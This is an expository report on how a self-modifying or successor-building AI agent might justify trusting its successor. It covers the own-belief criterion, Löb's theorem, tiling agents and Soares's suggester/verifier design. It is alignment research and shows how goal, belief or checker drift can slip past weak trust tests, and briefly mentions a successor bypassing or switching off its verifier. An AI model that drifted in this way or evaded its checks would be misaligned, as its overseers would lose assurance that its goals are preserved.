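# Trusting a Successor Agent by Its Own Beliefs, and How Such Criteria Permit Drift

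## Agents that build their own successors

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. An agent can pursue its goal by making another agent to carry on the work, as when a founder appoints a manager or a program writes a better program. The first agent is the *predecessor*, and the second is the *successor*. The successor will usually be more capable, since otherwise there is little reason to build it, and it may keep acting long after the predecessor can no longer correct it. So the predecessor needs a test for whether to trust the successor with the goal before building it.

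One simple test, the *own-belief criterion*, accepts a successor that takes only actions that the successor itself judges will achieve the goal. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the successor's judgement depends on how it represents the goal, what it believes about the world and what it accepts as sufficient grounds, and it may differ from its predecessor in any of these.

The question grew out of work on machines that improve themselves. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces the idea of such a machine to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence. It also cites the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that each improvement might lead to further ones and produce an "intelligence explosion". If that happened, the result would depend on whether the machine kept its original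 goal as it rewrote itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, formulated this concern as a problem in mathematical logic. According to the announcement of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 and April 2013, before releasing a draft.

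### Rewriting oneself as building another

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) treats self-modification as a special case of building another agent. In its example, you want a road to some city, so you give yourself stronger arms to lift the paving stones. You could also say that you built a new creature with your goal and stronger arms, and put it in your place. Both descriptions lead to the same prediction about the road. The second is quite natural for a computer program, because the new version is a separate text that happens to share most of the old one's code and runs on the same hardware.

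An agent that considers rewriting itself cannot assume that the new version will want what it wants just because it is the same agent. It has to examine the new version as it would any other machine. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why this is true of any agent that is physically part of the world it acts on. It contrasts such an agent with a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and never has to think about altering the brain that plays it. An agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings can change its own parts, on purpose or by accident, so it has to work out which changes will preserve its goals. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, from the same series, says there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. On that view, a royal family worried about its heirs and an agent that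 merely learns for many years face the same problem.

In practice, an agent that edits one part of itself can leave the part that encodes its goal untouched, while one that builds a successor from nothing has to write the goal down and may not know it in enough detail to do so. Treating self-modification as construction doesn't remove this difficulty, but the core question in both cases is what grounds the earlier agent has for relying on the later one.

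### Trust without prediction

A predecessor's trust in a smarter successor must not depend on predicting the successor's particular actions. Soares and Fallenstein explain that if the predecessor could work out what the successor would do in every situation and check each action against the goal, it would already know every action the successor was going to take, and the successor would not be any smarter than the predecessor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this observation the *Vingean principle*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed in 1993 how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than people. The principle rules out checking a smarter successor by backward induction, a standard tool in game theory that starts from the last move of a game and reasons back to the first.

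The principle concerns the quality of decisions, not every kind of capability. A road-builder that gives itself stronger arms can foresee exactly where they will put each stone, and the arms are still useful. Foreseeing its actions becomes difficult when it improves how it chooses them. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone, whose compliance with fixed rules of engagement engineers could verify with existing techniques, with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Nobody can list in advance what a good general will do, because much of the general's value lies in strategies that nobody else has thought of.

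People do trust agents without predicting their actions, though. *Robust Delegation* gives the example of someone driving to a new city, who plans the route and leaves the individual steps to a later self. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is a clearer example. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, and if they could have worked out moves that good themselves, they would have had little use for the machine. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations and how it scored them. According to the article *Vingean reflection*, this gave them a well-justified but abstract belief that Deep Blue was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end.

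Formally, this abstraction restricts what the predecessor's argument may contain. The argument may include a general statement, such as "whatever action the successor takes, it will first have established that the action achieves the goal", but may not rely on a table of the successor's action in each situation.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if the world rewards it only for its outward behaviour. A policy here assigns an action to every observation the agent could ever make. For every policy that includes some self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the two are equally good. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport find this short proof unsatisfying. A single calculation has fixed every later action, so there is no later decision for the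 agent to trust. A real agent also could not do the calculation. With two possible actions and thirty possible observations, an agent that decides case by case compares two options at a time, while an agent that chooses a whole policy compares 2³⁰, a little over a billion.

If the predecessor can't evaluate the successor's particular actions, it has to examine the parts of the successor that produce them. Three parts matter most. The *goal representation* is the expression or concept inside the agent that stands for its goal; for the road-builder it might be the sentence "a paved way runs from the village to the city". The *world model* is what the agent takes to be true or likely about its surroundings and the effects of its actions, such as where the river is and how much weight the ground will bear. The *checker* is the rules and procedure the agent uses to decide whether a judgement like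 "this action achieves the goal" is established. A strict checker might require a complete argument from stated premises, while a looser one might accept a good record in similar cases.

### Two models of belief

To reason about what a successor believes, a theory needs some definition of belief that a machine could satisfy. The literature works with two.

In the first, belief is proof. The agent starts from *axioms*, sentences that it accepts without argument, and it has rules for deriving further sentences from them. It believes a sentence when it has derived it. Suppose the road-builder has two axioms:

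- If the ford is paved, then a paved way runs from the village to the city.
- If the agent lays stone at the ford, then the ford is paved.

Together the axioms imply "if the agent lays stone at the ford, then a paved way runs from the village to the city". By proving this sentence, the agent comes to believe, in the model's sense, that laying stone achieves its goal, and the proof permits it to act. The model has no degrees of belief, so without the second axiom the agent would have no proof and would not act, however plausible the plan looked.

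In the second model, beliefs are probabilities. The agent assigns a probability to each possible result of an action, and a number, called a *utility*, to how good that result would be. It multiplies the two for each result, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total, its *expected utility*. Suppose a finished road over the hills is worth 60, a shorter road through the marsh is worth 100, and an unfinished road is worth nothing. If the agent gives the hill road a 0.9 chance of completion and the marsh road 0.5, the totals are 54 and 50, so it builds over the hills. A second agent with the same utilities, but a probability of 0.6 for the marsh road, gets 60 for the marsh and builds there. Both agents calculated correctly, but they started from different probabilities. These probabilities represent each agent's subjective beliefs, not objective facts about its situation,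 as Demski and colleagues say of their own formalism.

The example also shows that "the agent judges its action to achieve the goal" does not carry over unchanged from one model to the other. The second agent starts on the marsh road while giving it a 0.4 chance of failure, so it judges only that this action is the best one available.

Most of the early work on successors used proof, although probability looks more realistic. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's survey of that work, explains that the usual framework of expected utility does not respect the Vingean principle. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of whatever it considers. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this assumption with a box containing an elaborate contraption. Someone drops a ball into the box, and it will come out of one of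 two chutes. A standard probabilistic reasoner can be unsure which contraption is in the box, but once it knows that, it must also know where the ball comes out, however complex the contraption is. Likewise, a reasoner of this kind that knows the successor's program already knows everything the successor will do.

Agents that search for proofs don't have this defect. Such an agent can know another agent's program and prove something general about it without having proved what many of its particular actions will be. Relying on proofs also has some precedent, since engineers already use formal logic to verify software that must not fail, such as autopilots. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they offered proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. That description seems fair. Results about proof-based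 agents apply to a deliberately simple kind of reasoner, and how well they hold for agents that reason with probabilities is a separate question. Demski and colleagues do use expected utility, and they try to respect the principle by studying an agent that makes one decision at a time and is uncertain about its other decisions.

### Believing, and being right

Suppose the road-builder has built a successor, and the successor is about to lay stone at the ford. Three statements about this moment are easy to run together:

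- The successor believes that its action achieves the goal.
- The predecessor believes that the successor believes this.
- The action achieves the goal.

The successor can have a proof that its action will produce a road, the predecessor can believe that it has one, and the action can in fact produce a road, but any of these can be true without the others. Suppose the river is fast enough to carry loose stone away, so the axiom about paving the ford is false. The successor has a valid proof that laying stone produces a road, and the predecessor has read the successor's program and correctly concluded that it never acts without such a proof, but there will still be no road. If the predecessor had misread the program, it might believe that the successor had a proof when it had none. A successor with a hopeless map could also lay its stones in the wrong place and complete a road by luck. The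 predecessor wants a road, and only the statement about the action itself is about whether there will be one.

A reasoning system is *sound* if everything it establishes is true. If a sound successor has established that its action achieves the goal, then the action does achieve it, provided that the successor means by "the goal" what the predecessor means. A system can be unsound because it starts from a false axiom or because it uses a faulty rule of inference. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which requires only that the system never prove a contradiction. The successor at the river is unsound because its axiom is false, but it is consistent because reasoning from that axiom never leads it to a contradiction.

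Whether a successor is sound depends on the successor and the world, but the predecessor can judge this only through its own reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein give the argument one would like the predecessor to make: the successor reasons much as I do, my reasoning is sound, therefore the successor's reasoning is sound. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* places the key difficulty in the second step, since an agent cannot formally believe that "anything that I believe is true". For agents that believe by proof, the obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

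### Tiling

A successor may build a successor of its own. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the word "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, goals included, because the design then repeats like tiles across a floor. Demski and colleagues give a more careful definition. They divide an agent's life into moments at which it makes a single decision. In their definition, an earlier moment trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one, given the opportunity. A set of properties *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties. An agent keeps a tiling property because nothing in its own reasoning favours a change, so no outside guard is needed.

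Many attractive properties show no sign of tiling. *Robust Delegation* describes a cautious kind of agent, the quantilizer, which takes a set of options that its designers have reason to think are mostly safe and picks at random from, say, the top-scoring one per cent, rather than picking the single best. This limits the harm a faulty score can do. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer, or to remain one when it improves itself, so the caution might last only one generation.

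Properties also tend not to tile alone. Demski and colleagues point out that an argument that one property will persist usually depends on other properties, which must also persist for the argument to hold. For example, a successor could keep the rule "never act without a proof that the action achieves the goal" word for word while adopting a new axiom about the river, a more permissive notion of proof, or a slightly different goal.

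## Trusting a successor because it judges its actions to achieve the goal

A successor can keep its rule for acting while its beliefs or its goal change, so a predecessor needs to know exactly what that rule guarantees. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use the rule in a short argument by which a predecessor would come to trust the successor it is about to build. In the abstract that accompanied their draft in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), they warn that the most straightforward way of formalising self-modification produces a "Gödelian difficulty", a difficulty about what a formal system can prove about itself. The argument below formalises self-modification in that way, and the difficulty arises at its third step.

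### From the successor's rule to the predecessor's trust

Let G be a sentence that describes the goal, such as "a paved way runs from the village to the city". Both agents form their beliefs by proof, and both use the same G. For any action b available to the successor, write b → G for "if the successor takes b, then G". The successor takes b only when it has proved b → G. A *licence* for an action is a sentence whose proof permits an agent to take that action, so b → G is the successor's licence for b.

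The argument then goes as follows:

1. If the successor takes b, it has proved b → G.
2. The predecessor proves: for every b, if the successor takes b, then the successor has proved b → G.
3. The predecessor proves: for every b, if the successor has proved b → G, then b → G.
4. The predecessor proves: for every b, if the successor takes b, then G.

The first line is the successor's action rule, a fact about how the successor works. The second line has nearly the same wording, but it is a theorem that the predecessor has proved by reading the successor's design. For instance, the predecessor might find that every motor command passes through a routine that checks a proof and blocks the command if the proof is missing or faulty. The theorem covers every action at once, so it satisfies the Vingean principle.

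At this point the predecessor knows that a proof will exist, but not yet that what the proof establishes is true. The third line supplies what is missing. It is a special case of the *soundness schema*, the set of statements "if the system proves A, then A", one for each sentence A. With it, the predecessor can pass from "the successor has proved b → G" to b → G itself. The rest is elementary. Suppose the successor takes b. Then it has proved b → G, so b → G is true, and since it does take b, G is true as well. Writing □A for "the successor has proved A", the whole argument fits on three lines:

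- b → □(b → G)
- □(b → G) → (b → G)
- therefore b → G

Before building the successor, the predecessor must prove "if I build this successor, then G". The argument shows only that G follows from any action the successor takes, so it doesn't guarantee G if the successor never finds a proof and therefore never acts. The predecessor must either also prove that the successor will act, or use a weaker criterion that requires only a proof that building the successor leads either to G or to no change that matters.

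A predecessor that stops at the second line is using the own-belief criterion. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want the conclusion, which requires the soundness step, and most of their paper is about why a predecessor can't simply assume that step when the successor reasons as powerfully as it does. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, likewise defines trust as the ability to prove formally that the conclusions of later agents will be true. The own-belief criterion requires only that the later agent have reached those conclusions, so it is not the standard that this literature proposes.

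### Three conditions that would make the judgement reliable

The argument uses one sentence, G, for both agents' goals, and one word, "proved", for everything that goes into the successor's judgement. Taking these apart shows how much the criterion leaves open. Let G_S be the successor's goal representation and G_P the predecessor's. Let W be the successor's world model and C its checker. The own-belief criterion is then:

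*For every action b that the successor takes, C accepts "b → G_S" from W.*

Three further conditions would make a judgement of this kind reliable:

- **Goal:** if G_S is true, then G_P is true.
- **World model:** every statement in W that the successor relies on in judging its actions is true.
- **Checker:** C accepts a sentence only if it follows from the statements relied on.

If the successor meets the criterion and all three conditions hold, then every action it takes achieves the predecessor's goal. To prove this, suppose the successor takes some action b. The criterion requires its checker to have accepted b → G_S from W. The checker condition ensures that b → G_S follows from the statements in W that the successor relied on, and the world-model condition ensures that those statements are true, so b → G_S is true. Since the successor takes b, G_S is true, and so G_P is true by the goal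 condition.

The criterion alone implies none of the three conditions. To show this, we only need to describe, for each condition, a successor that meets the criterion but violates that condition.

Let the goal sentence G_S be "0 = 0", which is true whether or not anyone builds a road. The checker correctly accepts "if I take b, then 0 = 0" for every action b, so the successor can do anything and still meet the criterion.

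Adding the axiom "whatever I do, a road results" to the world model W lets the successor justify every action with a one-line proof. If it then uses that freedom to dig a hole, no road results and the axiom is false.

If the checker C accepts every sentence, the successor again has a licence for every action, including those whose licences do not follow from W.

Each of these successors violates one condition and satisfies the other two, so the conditions are also independent of one another. A predecessor that read their designs would notice that they are absurd. The examples show only that the criterion itself does not exclude them, and therefore that it does not exclude a successor whose goal, beliefs or standard of proof is wrong in some less obvious way.

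This report separates the three conditions for ease of explanation; Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not. In their argument, the goal condition holds by stipulation because both agents use the same G, and a single soundness requirement covers both the axioms and the rules of inference. There is still some reason to separate the conditions, because a predecessor would have to check the goal by comparing what two expressions mean, the axioms by looking at the river, and the rules of inference by examining a piece of logic.

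The goal condition requires only that the successor's goal imply the predecessor's. A successor that aims at "a paved way at least four metres wide runs from the village to the city" has a different goal representation from its predecessor, but any road that satisfies the successor also satisfies the predecessor. The successor will, however, turn down a good road that is too narrow. G_S could even be a contradiction, which meets the goal condition because a contradiction implies every sentence. A successor with true beliefs and a strict checker would then never find an action that achieves its goal, so it would do nothing. The three conditions therefore guarantee that the successor takes no action that fails the predecessor's goal, but not that it accomplishes anything.

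The three conditions that make the successor's judgement reliable can also hold without the predecessor being able to know that they do. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) makes this point in a closely related setting. Many possible successors are unsafe, and only some of the safe ones are *provably* safe, meaning that the predecessor can prove in its own theory that they have the required properties. An agent that acts on proofs can build only the provably safe ones.

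### Two registers

A numerical example is easier to calculate with than the road. Suppose a machine has two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. The goal is to make the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Success pays $20, leaving the registers untouched pays $0, and any other result costs $1000.

Suppose that the predecessor can multiply and add but has no method for finding the right pair. It considers building a successor that does. The successor represents the goal exactly as the predecessor does: the sum is 8 and the product is 12. Its world model contains ordinary arithmetic and two statements about the machine:

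- The instruction write(x, y) puts x in the first register and y in the second.
- Nothing else changes the registers before the payment.

Its checker accepts only valid proofs. If it finds no proof, it leaves the registers alone.

The successor first looks for candidate numbers. If one number is x, the other must be 8 − x. Their product must be 12, so x(8 − x) = 12, which rearranges to x² − 8x + 12 = 0, or (x − 2)(x − 6) = 0. The numbers are therefore 2 and 6, in either order. The successor picks write(2, 6) and proves the licence for it. Its statements about the machine imply that the instruction leaves 2 in the first register and 6 in the second. Since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, the instruction achieves the goal. The checker accepts the proof, and the successor writes the numbers.

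The action succeeds because all three conditions hold: the two agents mean the same thing by the goal, the instruction does what the successor believes it does, and the proof is valid. The registers therefore contain 2 and 6, and the $20 arrives. The algebra plays no part in permitting the action. If the successor had guessed 2 and 6, the same short proof would have permitted the same action, which would have been just as safe.

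Before building the successor, the predecessor doesn't know which numbers the successor will write. It can prove from the design that the successor will write nothing without a proof that the result meets the goal. If it can also prove that the successor's proofs are sound, it knows that the successor will either write a correct pair or leave the registers alone. Building the successor then pays $20 or $0, which can't be worse than doing nothing. If it can't prove soundness, it can't rule out the $1000 loss, because the successor might rely on an unsound proof and write an incorrect pair.

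### The criterion for agents that weigh probabilities

A successor that is only fairly sure the write instruction works has no proof of success, so it has to compare expected utilities.

Soares works out a version of this for agents in a *causal graph*, a diagram in which points represent variables and arrows show direct influence. An agent is one of the points. It takes an observation as input, and its action influences the points downstream. If one of those downstream points can become an agent, the first agent can build a successor there.

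Each of Soares's agents has three parts. A *suggester* searches for actions, together with proofs about them. A *verifier* checks each proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid. A *fallback policy* determines what the agent does if no proof passes. To pass, a proof must show that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback, given what the agent has observed. These agents still use proofs, but they prove statements about probabilities and utilities.

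Let U_S be the utility function as the successor represents it, and let E_S be the expectation that it calculates from its own probabilities. The own-belief criterion becomes:

*For every observation o, and every action a that the successor takes on observing o, either a is the successor's fallback action or C accepts, from W, that E_S[U_S | o, a] ≥ E_S[U_S | o, fallback].*

In the register example, the natural fallback is to leave the registers alone, which earns $0. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility, and the successor assigns probability p to the instruction working, which would earn $20, while failure would lose $1000. Writing 2 and 6 then has an expected value of 20p − 1000(1 − p), or 1020p − 1000, which is positive only if p is above about 0.9804. At p = 0.99 the expected value is $9.80, so the successor writes. At p = 0.98 it is −$0.40, so the successor leaves the registers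 alone. A successor that required a proof of success would leave them alone in both cases.

So the criterion guarantees less in this form, even when the successor's judgement is correct. If 0.99 is the right probability, the successor is right to write the numbers, but it will still lose $1000 one time in a hundred. The predecessor can hope the successor does at least as well as the fallback on average, but it can't expect every action to succeed.

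The three conditions need adjusting too. The checker condition changes little, since C must accept a comparison only if it follows from the successor's probabilities and utilities. For the goal condition, the sizes of the gains and losses matter as well as the order in which the two utility functions put the outcomes. Suppose the successor's function counts a wrong pair as −10 instead of −1000. It still ranks success first, untouched registers second and a wrong pair last, but the successor will write whenever p is above one third. The world-model condition is harder to carry over, because a probability of 0.99 is not true or false in the way that a statement about an instruction is. The condition needs a standard for a good probability, and the predecessor's own probabilities are one candidate.

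Soares avoids most of these questions by having the successor's proofs concern the predecessor's own utility function and expectations. To license the construction, the predecessor then has to prove four things:

- On every observation, the successor either follows its fallback or has a proof that its action is at least as good.
- The successor's fallback is at least as good as the predecessor's.
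- Whatever the successor's verifier accepts as proved is true.
- The building action really does install the successor's program.

Soares uses these to derive the licence. For any observation it might make, the successor will either follow its fallback or have a proof that its action is at least as good. By soundness, what it has proved is true, so its action is at least as good as its fallback on every observation. Summing over observations, weighted by their probabilities, shows that the successor as a whole is at least as good as its fallback policy, which is at least as good as the predecessor's. Since building installs that successor, building it is at least as good as the predecessor's fallback.

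The own-belief criterion corresponds to the item about what the successor has proved. Soundness is a separate requirement, as in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument, and the derivation fails without it. Replacing all-or-nothing goals with expected utility does not strengthen the criterion.

Soares also considers installations that can fail, for instance because of a cosmic ray or another agent's interference. The predecessor must then show instead that the average of the value of a failed installation and the value of the successor's fallback, weighted by their probabilities, is at least as high as the value of its own fallback. This can be demanding. Suppose both agents' fallbacks leave the registers alone, and one installation in a thousand goes wrong and scribbles on them. The average is −$1 against $0, so Soares's condition fails. The successor might earn $20 every time the installation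 works, making it worth almost $19 on average to build, but the condition counts only the value of its fallback. If a failed installation left the registers untouched, the average would be $0 and the condition would hold at any failure rate.

Soares offers Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots can build and program other robots, as an environment where an agent could prove such things about its own actions. An agent that knows Botworld's rules well enough can show that a given action will put a given program into another robot. Real environments do not allow this kind of certainty. In 2013 MIRI described the original paper's extension to expected utility as "very crude" and listed the choice of a basic decision criterion for probabilistic self-modifying agents as an open problem. Twelve years later, Demski and colleagues described their results for agents that maximise expected utility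 as a sketch.

### Why anyone would use so weak a test

The criterion's main advantage is that a predecessor can check it by reading the successor's program. Soares notes that if the successor has the suggester and verifier design, the predecessor can prove the corresponding item on his list by inspection, given a strong enough theory. The successor can have a different design, as long as the predecessor can prove that the successor never departs from its fallback without the required proof.

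This lets the predecessor focus its inspection on a small part of the successor, the verifier. The suggester may be enormous, and the predecessor may not understand how it generates suggestions, but a bad suggestion does no harm unless the verifier accepts it. In the register example, the predecessor could find a quadratic equation in the successor's code, never having seen one before, and still confirm that nothing is written to the registers without a checked proof. It must also check that the successor can't bypass the verifier or switch it off. The predecessor can investigate these questions by reading the program, but reading the program alone can't show whether the write instruction does what the successor believes.

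The criterion also lets the successor use knowledge that the predecessor lacks. Suppose the predecessor doesn't know what the write instruction does, and only the successor will get to read the machine's manual. If the successor could take only actions that the predecessor could itself prove successful, it would have to leave the registers alone even after reading the manual. Under the own-belief criterion, it can read the manual, prove that write(2, 6) works and collect the $20. Soares's formalism allows this directly, because the successor can assume its own observation in its proof, and the predecessor needs to know only in general how the successor will respond to what it observes.

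The own-belief criterion also lets a successor reason differently from its predecessor. A predecessor could instead require every successor to use exactly the same axioms and rules of proof as it does, but then no later agent could improve on them. That is a serious drawback if the point of building a successor is to get a better reasoner. The own-belief criterion avoids this restriction, but it also does not distinguish a better standard of proof from a worse one.

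The criterion excludes some bad successors. One that writes numbers at random fails it, and so does one that knows its numbers are wrong and writes them anyway. In the all-or-nothing model, the three conditions are provably sufficient, so if a successor that meets the criterion writes a wrong pair and loses the $1000, at least one condition failed: its goal representation doesn't imply the predecessor's, it relied on a false belief, or its checker accepted something that didn't follow.

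## Why a predecessor cannot simply prove its successor's beliefs true

If the predecessor could prove that everything its successor proves is true, it could rule out the $1000 loss in the register example before building the successor. Löb's theorem prevents this when the successor reasons as powerfully as the predecessor. Martin Löb found the theorem in the 1950s while answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability.

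Let T be a theory that contains ordinary arithmetic, and write □A for "T proves A". The soundness schema for T is then the set of all sentences □A → A. Löb's theorem is:

*If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.*

So T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only if it can prove A anyway. For example, let A be the falsehood 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 then amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T could prove this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

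### The proof

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions that together produce the theorem. Theories containing ordinary arithmetic satisfy all of them:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **Distribution:** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **Introspection:** T proves □A → □□A.
- **Self-reference:** for every A there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → A).

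The sentence L means roughly "if this sentence is provable, then A". Gödel showed how to write such sentences in arithmetic. He assigned a number to every sentence and every proof, so that statements about numbers can also be statements about sentences and proofs.

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. The proof runs as follows, where every line is something that T proves:

1. L → (□L → A), which is half of the self-reference condition.
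2. □L → □(□L → A), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 2 by distribution.
4. □L → □□L, by introspection.
5. □L → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → A, from line 5 and the supposition that T proves □A → A.
7. L, from line 6 and the other half of the self-reference condition.
8. □L, from line 7 by necessitation.
9. A, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the supposition only at line 6 and does not depend on what A is about. It is still valid when A is false, in which case T was already unsound.

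### Where the theorem stops the predecessor

Suppose the predecessor and the successor both reason in T. The soundness step in the predecessor's argument then requires T to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b. For each particular action, this is an instance of the schema with b → G in place of A. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it only if T already proves b → G.

In the register example, T would therefore have to prove "if the successor writes 1 and 1, the goal is achieved", and the same for every other pair of numbers. Since the successor also reasons in T, it would then have a licence to write any pair, so its licences would be worthless for telling which pairs achieve the goal. T includes enough arithmetic to prove that writing 1 and 1 fails, so it would also prove that the successor never writes them. But the successor's rule permits any action that has a licence, and if the successor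 did write 1 and 1, T would have proved a falsehood.

No consistent theory containing arithmetic can prove its own soundness schema, so an agent seems able to trust only reasoners weaker than itself. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. If the successor hands over a proof that write(2, 6) works, the predecessor can still check each line and then has a proof of its own. The obstacle applies to proofs it has not seen, which by the Vingean principle it has to rely on when the successor is smarter. An agent without a successor faces the same obstacle if it wants to rely on what it will prove tomorrow.

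Ahrenbach argues that the same problem arises in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, not only when belief is treated as proof. In these logics □A means "the agent knows A" or "the agent believes A", and several of them satisfy necessitation, distribution and introspection. If the agent can also consider self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows. The usual logic of knowledge has the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, which together with Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every sentence. In a logic of belief by Kraus and Lehmann, the agent believes every sentence of the form "if I believe A, then A", so adding self-reference makes it believe every sentence.

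These logics are consistent as they stand, so one could avoid the trouble by excluding self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people understand such sentences well, and that game theorists already rely on one when they define common knowledge as "A, and everybody knows this sentence". That seems a good reason to take the obstacle seriously for any agent that can think about its own beliefs, at least when those beliefs are all-or-nothing. Agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements have some other ways around it.

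### A chain of weaker theories

A predecessor can prove a weaker successor sound. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, which contains the axiom "if T proves A, then A" for every A. Let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If T is sound, every theory in this series is sound. An agent that reasons in T+1 can use the schema for T to complete the argument for a successor that reasons in T.

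An agent that starts with T+3 can therefore build a successor with T+2, which can build one with T+1, which can build one with T. The agent with T can't approve another with T, though it might approve one with a weaker theory. Starting with a stronger theory only delays this, even if the first agent has T+ω, which contains T+n for every n. That agent can approve a successor with T+1,000,000, but it has to choose some finite number, and the number falls with each successor after that.

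Each successor can prove less mathematics than its predecessor. For example, T+1 proves that T is consistent, but T does not. This loss would not affect the register example, because every theory in the series can prove that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. It matters when a successor tries to build a successor of its own. This is an awkward result for a theory of self-improvement, since the agents are supposed to get better at reasoning.

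Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer two technical ways to continue the chain. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes both as infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next, while no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. In the first, the nth theory has an axiom stating that the next theory is sound if n meets a certain condition. Each theory can verify the condition for its own n, but none can prove it for every n. The second, *parametric polymorphism*, replaces the falling number in T+n with a constant κ whose value the axioms do not specify. If the successor proves a statement about κ, the predecessor may infer the same statement about κ − 1. All the agents can then share one theory, provided that the goal is still worth having when κ is reduced by one.

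Weaver calls these constructions clever but notes their "nonstandard flavor", and suspects that any solution to the problem as posed will share it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write in their abstract that technical methods can avoid the obstacle but only partly address the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. Agents that trust every later agent may also each leave the work to the next for ever.

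### Letting "A is provable" license an action

Another approach is to change what an agent needs before it may act. Weaver imagines a machine that reasons in a theory S and may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. In four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the machine cannot act although it seems it should.

**Naturalistic trust.** The machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in S and reports back. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows that A is provable in S, but it can't infer A, because that inference requires the soundness schema. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

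In the case of reflective trust, there is no assistant. The machine has a short proof that A is provable, and perhaps even a procedure for writing out the proof of A, but the proof of A itself is astronomically long. The machine therefore still may not act, even though it knows that it could prove A.

Weaver resolves both cases by letting "A is provable in S" license any action that A licenses. The machine still hasn't proved that S is sound, and Löb's theorem still holds, but the machine can act on the assistant's report because its designer no longer requires a proof of A itself. This change isn't enough in the remaining two cases.

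Suppose the licence is the general statement "A(n) holds for every number n", and the machine has proved that, for every n, A(n) is provable. The amended rule doesn't apply, because this is weaker than having proved that the general statement is provable. Each number may have its own proof without any single proof covering them all.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design S so that the machine can always infer "for every n, A(n)" from "for every n, A(n) is provable". Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind allows this. Let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S". The following argument works inside S for any n. If n does not encode such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so A(n) is provable. If n does encode such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So S proves "for every n, A(n) is provable". If S could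 then infer "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The problem of disjunctive trust arises when the machine proves "either A is true, or A is provable" without proving either half. Both possibilities should permit the action, but the machine may act only if it has proved one of them on its own. Adding "it is provable that A is provable" to the list of sentences that permit the action, and so on without end, doesn't help.

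The machine cannot simply ignore the word "provable" wherever it occurs, because doing so can turn a theorem into a false statement. Weaver gives an example from Gödel's theorem. Arithmetic proves "if it is provable that arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1 is provable". If we delete both mentions of provability, this becomes "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Assertible but not thereby true

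To cover all four cases, Weaver adds the predicate *assertible* to the theory. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, which isn't the same as having a proof in a particular formal system. The axioms for assertibility allow some inferences that provability does not. For example, if every instance of a general statement is assertible, so is the general statement.

One axiom, *capture*, leads from A to "A is assertible". The converse principle, *release*, would lead from "A is assertible" to A, and Weaver leaves it out. Release would vouch for every justification at once, including any that used release itself, and this circularity leads to a contradiction. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible":

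1. Suppose L. Then L is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible. This is a contradiction, so L is false.
2. By release, if L were assertible it would be true. Since L is false, L is not assertible.
3. But "L is not assertible" is equivalent to L, so L is true after all.

Without release, the argument stops at its first line and causes no trouble. The theory also has to give up the law that every sentence is either true or false. Weaver does not assume this law for sentences about assertibility, because it would cause trouble too.

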